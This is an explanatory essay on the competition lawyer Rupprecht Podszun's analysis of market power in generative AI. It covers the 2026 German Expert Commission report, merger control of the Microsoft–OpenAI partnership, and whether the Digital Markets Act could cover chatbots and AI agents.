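# Rupprecht Podszun on market power and competition in generative AI

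## Where does Podszun see market power in generative AI?

Rupprecht Podszun is a German competition lawyer. He holds the chair for civil law and German and European competition law at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf and sits on the Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the German government on competition. Much of his work concerns large digital platforms. His list of publications (*Schriftenverzeichnis*, 2023) includes a 2018 handbook chapter on data and competition law, a 2020 expert opinion for the congress of German jurists on whether online platforms need stricter regulation, and, as editor, an article-by-article guide to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law for large platforms. In February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, he sent the Bundestag's inquiry into artificial intelligence a statement on what competition law could do about AI in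 the media.

Podszun holds that the few companies with market power over search, online shopping, smartphones and cloud computing are now extending it to AI, including generative AI, which produces text, images or software code on request. Market power is a company's ability to set prices and conditions without losing its customers to rivals. He set out this view most fully in April 2026, in the final report of a government commission he co-chaired.

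### The Expert Commission and its three voices

Germany's governing parties promised to set up the Commission on Competition and Artificial Intelligence (the Expert Commission) in one sentence of their 2025 coalition agreement. The economics ministry then asked it for recommendations on a competitive German and European AI industry and on Europe's technological sovereignty, with special attention to competition law. Its recommendations therefore had to serve two goals that sometimes conflict, keeping markets open and helping German and European companies win in them.

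The ministry appointed 15 professors, founders and executives. Podszun's co-chairs were Rolf Schumann, co-head of Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford University. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Final meeting of the expert commission on AI and competition* (2026), the group met five times from October 2025 and presented its results on 28 April 2026.

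The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz (the Expert Commission) as a whole adopted the seven principles and 20 recommendations in its report, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), though they do not necessarily match every member's opinion. Podszun and three Düsseldorf researchers, Sefqan Bendes, Maximilian Brand and Sebastian Steinert, wrote the commentary that explains the recommendations. Podszun takes responsibility for the commentary, and the other members did not agree its text. Individual members also contributed signed essays and statements.

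The commentary contains the detailed account of who holds power over AI. The jointly adopted text covers this in much less detail, but in it the members warn against lasting dependence on single chip makers and ask the government to rely less on dominant companies for software, AI models and cloud services. Podszun's signed essay is about creativity rather than power over AI. Its heroine is the film star and inventor Hedy Lamarr, and its culprits include risk-averse lawyers.

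Several members work for companies that stand to gain if German customers turn away from American suppliers. They include Schumann and Ferri Abolhassan, who heads Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems. Abolhassan used his statement in the report to promote the "sovereign" AI data centre that Telekom has built with Nvidia, SAP and Siemens. SAP and Siemens also had executives on the Expert Commission. One of the 20 recommendations would commit public bodies to be anchor customers for European AI infrastructure. At the launch, heise online's *AI and Competition* also noted that no one from civil society had a seat.

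Podszun answers that the ministry chose the members as individuals, not as delegates of their employers. He writes that interests naturally overlapped, but in his perception not in an improper or opaque way. Readers have to take his word for this. The overlap matters more for the remedies than for the diagnosis, since the most important market figures in the commentary come from outside sources such as a study for the European Parliament.

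### Four legal tools

Under merger control, companies must notify a competition authority of larger acquisitions before they complete them, and the authority must block any deal that would significantly impede effective competition.

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies after the fact. It allows a company to be dominant but forbids it to abuse that position, for example by shutting out rivals or imposing unfair terms. The authority must prove both dominance and abuse in each case, which can take a very long time. In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission received complaints in 2009 and issued its decision in 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice gave the final ruling in 2024.

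The DMA, which has applied since May 2023, was partly a response to such delays. The European Commission designates companies as gatekeepers because businesses depend on them to reach users. Each designation covers particular core platform services, such as a search engine or a virtual assistant, and normally follows once a service passes 45 million end users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Gatekeepers must then meet fixed duties, without proof of harm in the individual case. For example, they may not rank their own products above those of others, and they must open certain functions to competitors. As of April 2026, the gatekeepers were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

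Section 19a of the German Competition Act applies to companies rather than to individual services. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, must first find that a company is of paramount importance across markets, as it has for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It can then prohibit certain practices anywhere in that company's business, including AI, but each prohibition needs its own decision. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are all prominent in Podszun's account of AI, are on neither list.

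### From chips to agents

Podszun and his co-authors describe AI as a stack of layers, each dependent on the one below: electricity and network connections, chips, cloud, data, foundation models (large models that are trained on broad data and can serve many uses) and applications. They argue that almost every layer has bottlenecks, where individual companies control access to the next layer.

Nvidia is the bottleneck in chips. The commentary puts its share of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), on which most developers train and run their models, at more than 80% and its gross margins at more than 70%. Even Telekom's data centre runs on 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. Software makes Nvidia harder to leave. Küsters and Kullas (2026) explain in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a study for the think tank cep, that AI researchers have built their tools around CUDA, Nvidia's programming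 platform, so anyone who changes chips faces substantial re-engineering. They see Google, which designs its own AI chips and has begun to sell them to others, as the most credible challenger. This is a little awkward for a diagnosis that centres on integrated giants, because the company putting pressure on Nvidia controls part of another bottleneck. Europe also holds a bottleneck through the Dutch company ASML, which leads the world market for the lithography machines that chip factories need. Podszun and his co-authors count ASML as a success story.

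Developers train their models in the cloud, and most user requests run there too. In the EU, Amazon Web Services has about 30% of the cloud market, Microsoft Azure 25% and Google Cloud 15%, while the share of European providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2025. The British competition authority found that few customers switch provider, and that those who use several clouds still spend most of their money with one. Technical differences and the fees that providers have charged for taking data out make it harder to move. The EU's Data Act bans such switching charges from January 2027, and Amazon and Google have already dropped their exit fees.

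These shares cover cloud infrastructure in general, not the narrower business of renting out computing power for AI, where specialists such as CoreWeave compete with the very large cloud providers, known as hyperscalers. A 30% share also wouldn't normally be enough to show dominance under Article 102, since the EU courts presume dominance only from about 50%.

Podszun's stronger point about the cloud concerns the contracts between cloud providers and model makers. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Amazon has announced an investment of $50 billion in OpenAI, which has committed in return to buying $100 billion of computing power from Amazon. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and its preferred partner for training. Anthropic also has a large deal with Google. According to the commentary, a business that wants a particular model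 ends up using the cloud tied to it, and a cloud provider can steer its existing customers towards its own models or those of its partners.

Podszun's concern about data is that some companies have material their competitors cannot collect. Developers trained the existing language models mostly on text from the open web. Alphabet also has YouTube, and Meta has Facebook and Instagram; both train models on what people post there. This material becomes more valuable as machine-written text fills the web, because models trained on other models' output may deteriorate.

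Users also generate data, since every question, click and correction can show a provider where its system fails. The provider improves the system, and the better system attracts more people, who supply more corrections. Podszun and his co-authors think this loop disproportionately favours companies with many users. The mechanism is plausible and familiar from search engines, but it is still unclear how much it adds to the quality of a language model.

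Küsters and Kullas rate the competition problem in training data as moderate. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that refined its R1 model with some 600,000 machine-generated samples, and to the growing role of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and receives rewards for good results. That method depends more on carefully built tasks than on large amounts of text. Licensing, however, makes the problem worse, because few start-ups could pay for a deal like News Corp's contract with OpenAI, which is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

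Podszun's case for market power is weakest for foundation models themselves. He and his co-authors write that a lively early contest has given way to concentration on a few models, which they attribute to network effects, the cost of computing power, the need for data and the ease of distribution through existing products. They have market shares for chips and cloud, but for foundation models they cite an *Economist* headline of April 2026, according to which the development of AI depends on five men: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. That dependence may be alarming, but five rivals are not a monopoly. According to heise online's *Commission Competition and AI*, Schumann said at the presentation that the game in large language models was already lost. He was speaking of Germany's chances, however, and Germany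 can fall behind even if the leading companies compete fiercely with one another.

The argument for market power is stronger in distribution. Google has built its Gemini model into its search engine, Microsoft has put its assistant Copilot into Office, and Meta for a time allowed only its own assistant on WhatsApp. The maker of an independent chatbot has to persuade people to seek it out, while these assistants appear in products people already use. Google, Microsoft and Meta also get feedback from that use, so their advantage in distribution increases their advantage in data.

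Podszun's most forward-looking concern is AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent that books a trip might read the user's calendar, search the websites of railways and hotels, and pay. Whoever runs the agent decides which offers the customer sees. The commentary describes such agents as possible "gatekeepers for consumption" that could displace comparison sites and booking platforms. The agent's owner has a conflict of interest if it also sells travel or advertising. Google has already integrated its agent into Android, and Amazon's "Buy for Me" function makes purchases for users on other shops' websites.

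Küsters and Kullas agree with Podszun here, having become more worried about services between 2024 and 2026. Their leading example, however, is OpenAI rather than one of the old platforms. In October 2025 it opened ChatGPT to outside services such as Booking.com, Expedia and Spotify, which customers can use without leaving the conversation. So a new layer between businesses and customers may well emerge, and a newcomer may own part of it.

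In his signed introduction to the report, Podszun writes that the big models come from the United States and not from Germany chiefly because of highly innovative companies with aggressive business strategies and outstanding research, and not primarily because of badly designed rules. His allies in the sovereignty debate do not always concede this. The concession narrows his claim, because competition law does not punish a company for being better. His objection therefore has to be to how these companies extend and protect their lead.

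### How concentrated is the market?

Küsters and Kullas are credible on this point because they once shared the fear that a single company would win the market. In March 2024 cep described foundation models as a "winner-takes-most" market led by OpenAI. By January 2026 Küsters and Kullas had largely withdrawn that assessment. Anthropic and Google had caught up, and on some benchmarks the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and adapt, had shrunk from 8% to 1.7% within a year. DeepSeek put the cost of training the model on which R1 is based at only $5.6 million.

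They do not conclude that all is well. In one dataset they cite, closed models handled 80% of usage although they cost six times as much as open ones on average, and customers often stayed with them even where an open model was both cheaper and better. Habit and brand may therefore protect a supplier that technology no longer protects. (The data come from one platform with about 1% of the world market, so they can only hint at this.)

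Küsters and Kullas agree with Podszun about computing power, finding that it remained the most serious bottleneck and that Nvidia's position had grown stronger. Running a model of a given quality has become much cheaper. For performance at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the price fell more than 280-fold in two years. But developers who want to compete with the most advanced models need ever larger data centres, and now also scarce grid connections, which only the richest companies can reliably secure. Küsters and Kullas think lively competition between models may hide a market structure that is becoming harder to change.

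The economic consultancy RBB was more optimistic in *Prompt (market) response* (2025), a study supported by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group. RBB found "vibrant competition", with heavy investment, new entrants and customers who buy from several suppliers, and no current evidence that incumbents were entrenching themselves. It warned that intervening too early could chill innovation, and wanted enforcement only where there was clear evidence of harm. The funding calls for caution, but it isn't enough to dismiss the study, since cep reached a similar verdict on models half a year later, though not on chips and cloud.

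Much of the dispute is about when to act. RBB asks for proof of harm. Podszun and his co-authors reply that authorities made the mistake of waiting for such proof with the digital platforms, whose power they can now hardly break up. Stucke and Ezrachi likewise argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it, though their support is not wholly independent, because Ezrachi sat on the Expert Commission. They describe a competitive market as one in which every layer of the supply chain has several rivals and no company operates on more than one layer. Google, whose chips are the best hope against Nvidia, does not meet this demanding standard because it operates on several layers.

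The market for language models offers evidence for both sides. In March 2024, versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 dominated the Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for these models. By November 2025, Küsters and Kullas report, that dominance had eroded substantially: Anthropic's Claude led in writing code, with 42% of the market against OpenAI's 21%, while Google's Gemini excelled at very long inputs and at tasks that combine text with other media. Because OpenAI lost so much of its lead in under two years, the market does not look like a settled monopoly.

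Yet none of the three makers is independent of the hyperscalers. Google is one of them and trains Gemini in its own cloud. OpenAI has received capital and computing power from Microsoft and Amazon, although a large contract with Oracle has made it less reliant on Microsoft. Anthropic has taken money from Amazon and trains its models in Amazon's cloud. Its other large deal is with Google, whose Gemini competes directly with Claude.

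## Why did merger control not catch Microsoft–OpenAI, and what would he change?

Podszun and his co-authors partly blame the competition authorities for the ties between model makers and hyperscalers. In their commentary for the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, they write that the authorities had a powerful tool in merger control but still let the most powerful American companies all but absorb young AI firms such as OpenAI. The big companies rarely bought these firms outright. Instead, they formed partnerships, took minority stakes, or hired key staff ("acqui-hires").

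In Germany, Microsoft escaped review because it gained its influence over OpenAI years before OpenAI had much business there. Podszun wants the law to count expected future business as well. This change probably would not have caught the deal.

### The partnership since 2019

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. According to Groza's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, Microsoft reportedly added another $2 billion over the next few years, and in January 2023 it announced up to $10 billion more. It also began to build OpenAI's models into its own products.

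Microsoft had no formal say in how OpenAI was run. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and then pressed the board to take him back. After he returned, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while the British competition authority was examining the partnership.

The ties have loosened since then. OpenAI began using Oracle's data centres in 2024, and in January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself. OpenAI then valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion. Microsoft still kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure remained the only cloud through which other companies could connect their software to OpenAI's models.

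Both privileges ended on 27 April 2026. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published that day, it can sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap. The Expert Commission's report, presented the next day, still described the Azure exclusivity as in force.

### The German assessment

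The Bundeskartellamt made its decision in September 2023, according to its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023). *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* explains that the authority asked two questions. It could review the partnership only if the answer to both was yes.

One question was whether the partnership amounted to a concentration, the legal term for a merger or a comparable link between companies. EU law requires that one company gain control of another, while German law requires only "material competitive influence". The Bundeskartellamt concluded that Microsoft had gained such influence in 2019, or at the latest in 2021, when the partners deepened their cooperation.

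The other question was whether Microsoft had to notify the deal. Notification duties usually depend on turnover, and start-ups often have very little. Since 2017 Germany has therefore had an additional threshold based on the value of the deal. If the buyer pays more than €400 million, the companies may have to notify even when the target has hardly any sales. This applies only if the target has substantial operations in Germany, and OpenAI had none there until 2023.

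When Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI had no German business. It did by January 2023, so the Bundeskartellamt also examined Microsoft's new investment that month. Strengthening an existing link between companies can trigger a new duty to notify, but the authority found no such strengthening of Microsoft's influence.

The authority published this result two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Its president, Andreas Mundt, had said it would have to look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

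The European Commission and the British authority also examined the partnership. The Commission concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. The British authority did not decide until March 2025. Microsoft acknowledged during that inquiry that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019, and the authority thought Microsoft's part in Altman's return might have increased its control, but it ultimately found no merger. All three inquiries ended at the question of jurisdiction, so no authority decided whether the partnership harmed competition.

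### Inflection and Run:ai

The commentary names two other deals as examples of the same pattern. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the employees of Inflection AI, the developer of the chatbot Pi. The contracts also covered financing and the use of Inflection's intellectual property. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the Bundeskartellamt treated the package as a de facto takeover and therefore as a merger. The price exceeded €400 million, but the deal again lacked enough activity in Germany for merger control to apply, because Pi had too few users there.

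Podszun and his co-authors note that the US Federal Trade Commission suspects companies design most acqui-hires to avoid merger control. That design would not have helped Microsoft in Germany, where the authority considered the substance of its deal with Inflection rather than the form. The European Commission's case collapsed because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024, in Illumina–Grail, that national authorities cannot refer deals to the Commission if they have no power to review them themselves. Two weeks later the Commission announced that it would take no decision on Inflection. The British authority reviewed the deal and cleared it.

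Of the three deals, only Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai received a full EU review, and it was a conventional takeover. Run:ai is an Israeli company whose software distributes work among GPUs. The deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, but Italy's competition authority has a call-in power, which lets it demand a review of some deals below the normal thresholds. It used that power and referred the case to the European Commission, which cleared the purchase without conditions in December 2024. The Expert Commission declined to recommend such a power.

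### A threshold that looks ahead

The members of the Expert Commission jointly asked for closer control of mergers, passive shareholdings, AI partnerships and acqui-hires. They also wanted authorities to spell out new theories of harm, reasoned accounts of how a deal would damage competition. Podszun's commentary sets out the concrete changes to the law.

He and his co-authors want the EU to adopt a threshold based on deal value, as Germany and Austria have done. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness made a similar proposal. Such a threshold would subject expensive purchases of young companies to EU review, but it wouldn't have caught Microsoft–OpenAI. EU merger control would still apply only where one company gains control of another, and the European Commission found that Microsoft had not. In the commentary, they do not propose replacing control with the lower German standard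 of influence. This is a large omission because their reform is meant to capture partnerships and minority stakes.

In Germany, they would broaden the domestic activity requirement to also cover targets that are *likely* to become substantially active in the country. The Monopolies Commission, of which Podszun is a member, asked for this in 2022. According to the law firm Noerr, Mundt has proposed the same change and would also lower the value threshold to €300 million. The existing threshold has led to around 130 cases, mainly in technology and pharmaceuticals.

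Under the present test and Podszun's amended one, Microsoft's two best-documented investments come out as follows:

| | July 2019: $1 billion | January 2023: up to $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| New or deeper influence? | Yes, in 2019 or at the latest in 2021 | No |
| Value above €400 million? | Yes | Yes |
| Substantial activity in Germany? | No | Starting in 2023 |
| Present test | No review | No review |
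| Amended test | Depends on the forecast | No review |

The amendment makes no difference to the larger investment, made in 2023. The commentary mentions this $10 billion and says the Bundeskartellamt could not review the partnership because OpenAI lacked activity in Germany. That explains why it could not review the 2019 investment, but in 2023 the obstacle was that Microsoft already had influence over OpenAI. A forecast of OpenAI's activity in Germany would not change that.

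The answer therefore depends on what an official could have predicted in July 2019. OpenAI was then a research laboratory without a consumer product, more than three years away from releasing ChatGPT. Someone could have argued that Microsoft would not pay $1 billion for research it never expected to sell, and that it would sell any resulting product in Germany. Podszun and his co-authors lean towards this kind of inference when they write that a target's price reflects its prospects. But if a high price is enough to prove future German business, the requirement excludes almost nothing and parliament would have little reason to keep it. If the authority instead needs evidence of actual plans for a product, the 2019 investment would probably escape merger control again.

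A forecast would have been easier in 2021, because OpenAI had begun selling access to its GPT-3 model. Inflection fits the amended test even better, because it already had a chatbot on the market and investors had put $1.3 billion into it the year before.

Podszun and his co-authors answer doubts about forecasting by pointing out that merger control relies on forecasts anyway. That is true when an authority assesses how a deal will affect competition. But here the companies themselves would have to predict the target's future to know whether they must notify, and they risk a fine if they complete a notifiable deal without clearance. Noerr warns that Mundt's version could soften thresholds that are now clearly foreseeable.

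The commentary rejects call-in powers for Germany because of the same concern about legal certainty. It is hard to see why that concern counts against one and not the other. A call-in power would leave the difficult judgement to the authority, and a short deadline could limit how long companies wait for it.

### Why review would not be enough

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 prompted Germany to adopt its value threshold, because WhatsApp's turnover was too small for a German review. The European Commission still reviewed the deal, at Facebook's request, in place of several national authorities, and cleared it. It found that WhatsApp and Facebook's Messenger were not close competitors and that people could easily use several messaging apps. Facebook went on to own two of the most widely used messaging services in the world.

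Podszun and his co-authors conclude that authorities also need better theories of harm. In a conventional review of Microsoft–OpenAI in 2019, an authority would have asked whether the two companies sold competing products, which they barely did, and whether Microsoft could cut its rivals off from something they needed. Under the commentary's approach, the authority would look at Microsoft's whole ecosystem and ask what OpenAI's models would add to Windows, Office and Azure together. It would check whether competitors might lose access to data, computing power, models, interfaces or skilled staff, including through subtle methods such as giving selected start-ups worse technical connections.

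The authority would also consider which lines of research might disappear. Podszun and his co-authors hold that innovation comes from a diversity of paths, and that this diversity grows when companies break out of established ecosystems. They also want the authority to look further ahead, considering a company's future capabilities and the points at which a market might tip towards one supplier.

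They call these proposals first pointers, and the proposals need more work. One is that authorities must stop acquirers with unprecedented control over digital infrastructure, such as the gatekeepers, from expanding. That is an objection to the buyer, and it doesn't explain how a particular deal would do damage. They also suggest considering Europe's resilience and sovereignty, but a merger can make Europe more dependent on America without reducing competition. Looking further ahead also leads to more mistakes, as cep's abandoned winner-takes-most forecast shows.

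### Division of labour or dependence?

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks authorities have little reason to intervene. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) describes the partnership as an efficient division of labour. OpenAI was good at research, and Microsoft had the money and the data centres. Venture capitalists may be unwilling to fund such an expensive and risky project, and a company without revenue cannot easily go public. The partnership may therefore have been necessary for OpenAI to enter the market, and it gave Google a serious new rival.

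Barnett adds that Microsoft held a minority stake without voting rights and could not keep OpenAI's models from others. Microsoft also invested in OpenAI's competitors, including the French developer Mistral. Barnett reads this as a hedge by a company unsure where the market was heading. He explains acqui-hires partly by the same need for capital, and argues that anyone who calls such deals harmful has to show how a firm like OpenAI could otherwise have raised the money and entered the market as quickly.

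This is a strong argument against banning partnerships, but it applies less to their terms. Microsoft could have financed OpenAI without becoming its only cloud provider, and most of Barnett's evidence that the relationship was open dates from June 2024 or later, five years after it began. Microsoft's lack of voting rights is also weak evidence that it lacked influence, since it acknowledged its influence to the British authority. A shortage of capital explains why founders sell through acqui-hires, but the market still loses an independent developer, and Barnett accepts that regulators were right to be concerned about these deals.

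Josef Drexl and Daria Kim are closer to Podszun. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *The Dilemma of AI Alliances* (2025), they think traditional competition law has limited ability to deal with such partnerships, because it is often unclear which theory of harm applies, if any, and how a given strategy affects innovation. They propose treating competition in innovation as a discovery procedure. Nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed, so the law should keep developers free to try different ones. A cooperation agreement should not unduly restrict how a developer licenses its models or what research it pursues.

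That makes Podszun's "diversity of paths" more practical, because an authority can read a contract and strike out a clause. Groza likewise argues that the design of partnerships matters more than their existence. The British authority counted 90 partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, and Groza sees little to worry about if they are open to any start-up and not exclusive. The Bundeskartellamt pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI must keep their cooperation within the ordinary competition rules precisely because they do not count as affiliated companies. An authority could use the ban on anti-competitive agreements against a harmful exclusivity clause, whatever the value of the deal and without any forecast. Groza therefore goes too far in believing that no meaningful tool exists for collaborations that are neither mergers nor cartels.

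### Did Microsoft absorb OpenAI?

OpenAI's later conduct does not support the claim that Microsoft all but absorbed it. OpenAI has rented servers from Microsoft's competitors Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, which a company that had absorbed it would not normally allow. In February 2026, OpenAI made Amazon the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Microsoft suggested it might dispute that deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Amazon has since completed its $50 billion investment and holds roughly 5% of OpenAI, as Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* reports, citing the *Financial Times*.

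Microsoft has also been preparing for more distance from OpenAI. Sweezy (2026) writes in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft is developing its own frontier models and is free to compete with OpenAI directly.

The two companies still depend on each other financially. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to one analysis of Microsoft's filings reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). OpenAI is therefore a customer Microsoft could hardly do without, which is an unusual position for an absorbed company.

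A more modest version of Podszun's claim still holds. Microsoft had privileged access to the leading model maker for years, and no authority ever examined how this affected competition. OpenAI's bargaining position has since improved, but largely because it turned to other hyperscalers, so hyperscalers as a group lost little.

### Where reform stands

None of the threshold changes was law when the commentary appeared in April 2026. The EU had no threshold based on deal value, and German law still required the target to be active in Germany at the time of the deal. Ezrachi also called for more flexible thresholds in his statement in the Expert Commission's report.

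The European Commission was meanwhile revising the guidelines that explain how it assesses mergers. Guidelines need no new legislation, so theories of harm may change first. The member states would have to agree to amend the Merger Regulation to introduce an EU value threshold, and the German parliament would have to pass an act to introduce the forward-looking test there.

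## Can the rules for large platforms be applied to AI?

Merger control can stop a company from buying more market power, but it doesn't address the power a company already has. Podszun relies on the DMA and Section 19a for that. Both already apply to AI features in the big platforms' products. ChatGPT and other independent chatbots could come under the DMA without a new law, but the European Commission would have to interpret the current one broadly. The larger obstacle is time, since the Commission has missed its own target date for deciding on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

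### Enforce some rules, simplify others

In one of its seven principles, the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz distinguishes rules that promote competition from rules that burden companies excessively without recognisable benefit. It places competition law and the DMA in the first group and asks the German government to press for their enforcement. It wants other EU digital laws simplified. Axel Metzger, a Berlin law professor, writes in his statement that the Expert Commission recommends a moratorium on new EU digital laws until the EU has simplified, consolidated and applied its existing ones. He also wants the EU to go further with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the data protection regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and other laws.

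The distinction lets Podszun defend strict platform rules while calls for deregulation are popular. But nobody favours burdensome rules that achieve nothing, and the disagreement is over which rules those are. The DMA itself forbids gatekeepers from combining personal data from different services without the user's consent. This protects privacy much as the GDPR does. Podszun and his co-authors also want to use it to stop companies from pooling data across their services to train AI, so strict data protection can help open a market.

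Metzger also rejects additional regulation without evidence of market failure, especially in dealings between businesses. Yet in Recommendation 11, the Expert Commission asks for the DMA's duties to be developed further for AI and for cloud computing, which is largely sold to businesses. A moratorium is compatible with enforcing the existing DMA but harder to reconcile with adding duties to it.

Podszun does not want to repeat the delay that let digital platforms entrench themselves. The EU wrote the DMA before generative AI was widely used, so the DMA's list of core platform services does not mention AI.

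### How an AI service comes under the DMA

The DMA already applies to AI that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service, such as Gemini in Android or the AI that Amazon uses in its marketplace. In January 2026 the European Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do for rival AI services under its duties to share search data and open up Android. However, the DMA covers AI in this way only if the company is already a gatekeeper.

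Independent chatbots could qualify as virtual assistants under the DMA, a category that people mostly associated with Siri and Alexa when the EU wrote the law. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes tasks or questions, including written ones, and on that basis gives access to other services or controls a connected device. Podszun and his co-authors think the definition covers ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, and can cover agents too.

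It is doubtful whether chatbots always provide access to other services, as the definition requires. A chatbot that writes a poem does not, but ChatGPT does when it links to services such as Booking.com. An agent that books a train also fits the definition.

In the commentary, Podszun and his co-authors envisage a new category in the long run for agents that act more independently. The European Commission would first have to conduct a market investigation, for which it has 18 months, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to amend the DMA. Podszun and his co-authors want this investigation to start soon, but they are wary of a category as broad as "generative AI" because they think narrowly defined services fit the DMA's logic better.

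### Would ChatGPT qualify?

The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if the company is large enough and its service has had enough users for three years. ChatGPT would do as follows:

| Condition | ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Company worth at least €75 billion, or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion | Met: the value of Microsoft's 27% stake in October 2025 implied about $500 billion for OpenAI |
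| Same service in at least three EU countries | Met |
| 45 million monthly end users in the EU | Met: 120.4 million for the search function alone, on average, in the six months to September 2025 |
| 10,000 business users a year in the EU | Depends on who counts as a business user |
| Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years | Doubtful |

OpenAI published the user figure under another law, the Digital Services Act, which counts users somewhat differently. But the figure is so far above 45 million that the difference is unlikely to matter.

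Business users are harder to count. Under an annex to the DMA, the business users of a virtual assistant are the developers who make an application available through it. Booking.com would count, but a hotel that ChatGPT merely recommends would not. The commentary takes up a proposal to count every business that the AI selects, much as the DMA counts businesses whose websites appear in a search engine's index. ChatGPT, with 120 million monthly users, would then easily meet the threshold of 10,000 businesses, because it would need to select only one new business for every 12,000 users.

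The European Commission could adopt this count by interpreting the law broadly, or by changing the definition in a delegated act, which does not require a full legislative procedure. The proposal is sensible, because a hotel can depend on ChatGPT for customers without having built an app for it. But almost any chatbot with 45 million end users would also select 10,000 businesses, so the business threshold would exclude few chatbots that meet the user threshold.

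The three-year condition could delay designation further. OpenAI reported only about 41 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2025. On those figures alone, the three years would run from 2025 to 2027. ChatGPT as a whole has more users than its search function, so it may meet the condition sooner.

The thresholds are not decisive, however. Apple notified the European Commission about Apple Maps and Apple Ads in November 2025. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*, the Commission decided in February 2026 that neither was an important gateway between businesses and end users, noting among other things that relatively few people in the EU used Apple Maps. The Commission can also designate a service that misses the thresholds if an investigation shows that businesses depend on that service to reach their customers.

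### Would designation burden the challengers?

Designating ChatGPT would subject the company that has done most to challenge Google to the DMA. The financial threshold would exempt start-ups, but not OpenAI. Some of the proposed duties could help the existing gatekeepers. Podszun and his co-authors suggest extending the duty to share search data to virtual assistants. The current duty benefits any other search engine, so if the EU extended it unchanged, Google could ask OpenAI for data.

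In the Expert Commission's report, the economist Fiona Scott Morton of Yale University recommends that governments help the companies in second or third place catch up with the leader. That would mean helping OpenAI against Google in search, and it might mean the reverse for chatbots.

The DMA offers a partial solution for companies that do not yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably gain one soon. The European Commission can impose only selected duties on them, such as letting users take their data elsewhere. But these duties cannot include the ban on self-preferencing (ranking one's own products above others), which is one of the rules Podszun most wants for AI agents.

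It would be sensible to start by designating the assistants of companies that also control a phone operating system, a search engine or a messaging service, because they have the advantage in distribution. This would also fit Podszun's diagnosis better than designating every large chatbot at once. In his commentary, however, Podszun calls the designation of chatbots and agents, including ChatGPT, the most urgent competition policy project in AI applications.

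### Agents that favour their owners

Podszun and his co-authors propose changing two of the DMA's bans so that gatekeepers cannot use agents to steer customers towards their own services.

One of these rules bans tying, which means making one product a condition of getting another. For example, a gatekeeper currently may not force people who use one of its core platform services to use its payment service as well. Podszun and his co-authors would extend this ban to AI agents, so Google could no longer require Android users to use its agent. That would protect people's right to choose, but many would probably keep whichever agent came with the phone.

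They also want the EU to clarify that the ban on self-preferencing applies to gatekeepers' agents. This would require less rewriting of the law than one might expect, because the DMA's definition of ranking expressly includes virtual assistants and cases in which the user receives only one result. An agent that books one hotel without showing the customer a list can therefore count as ranking hotels.

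Enforcing it would be harder. An official can compare the positions of two shops on a search page, but an agent's choice may depend on the customer's calendar, past trips and budget, and the same request may produce a different answer the next day. An authority could run thousands of test bookings to check whether the agent picks its owner's services more often than price and quality would justify. It would still have to decide what an impartial agent would have chosen, and customers may disagree about that.

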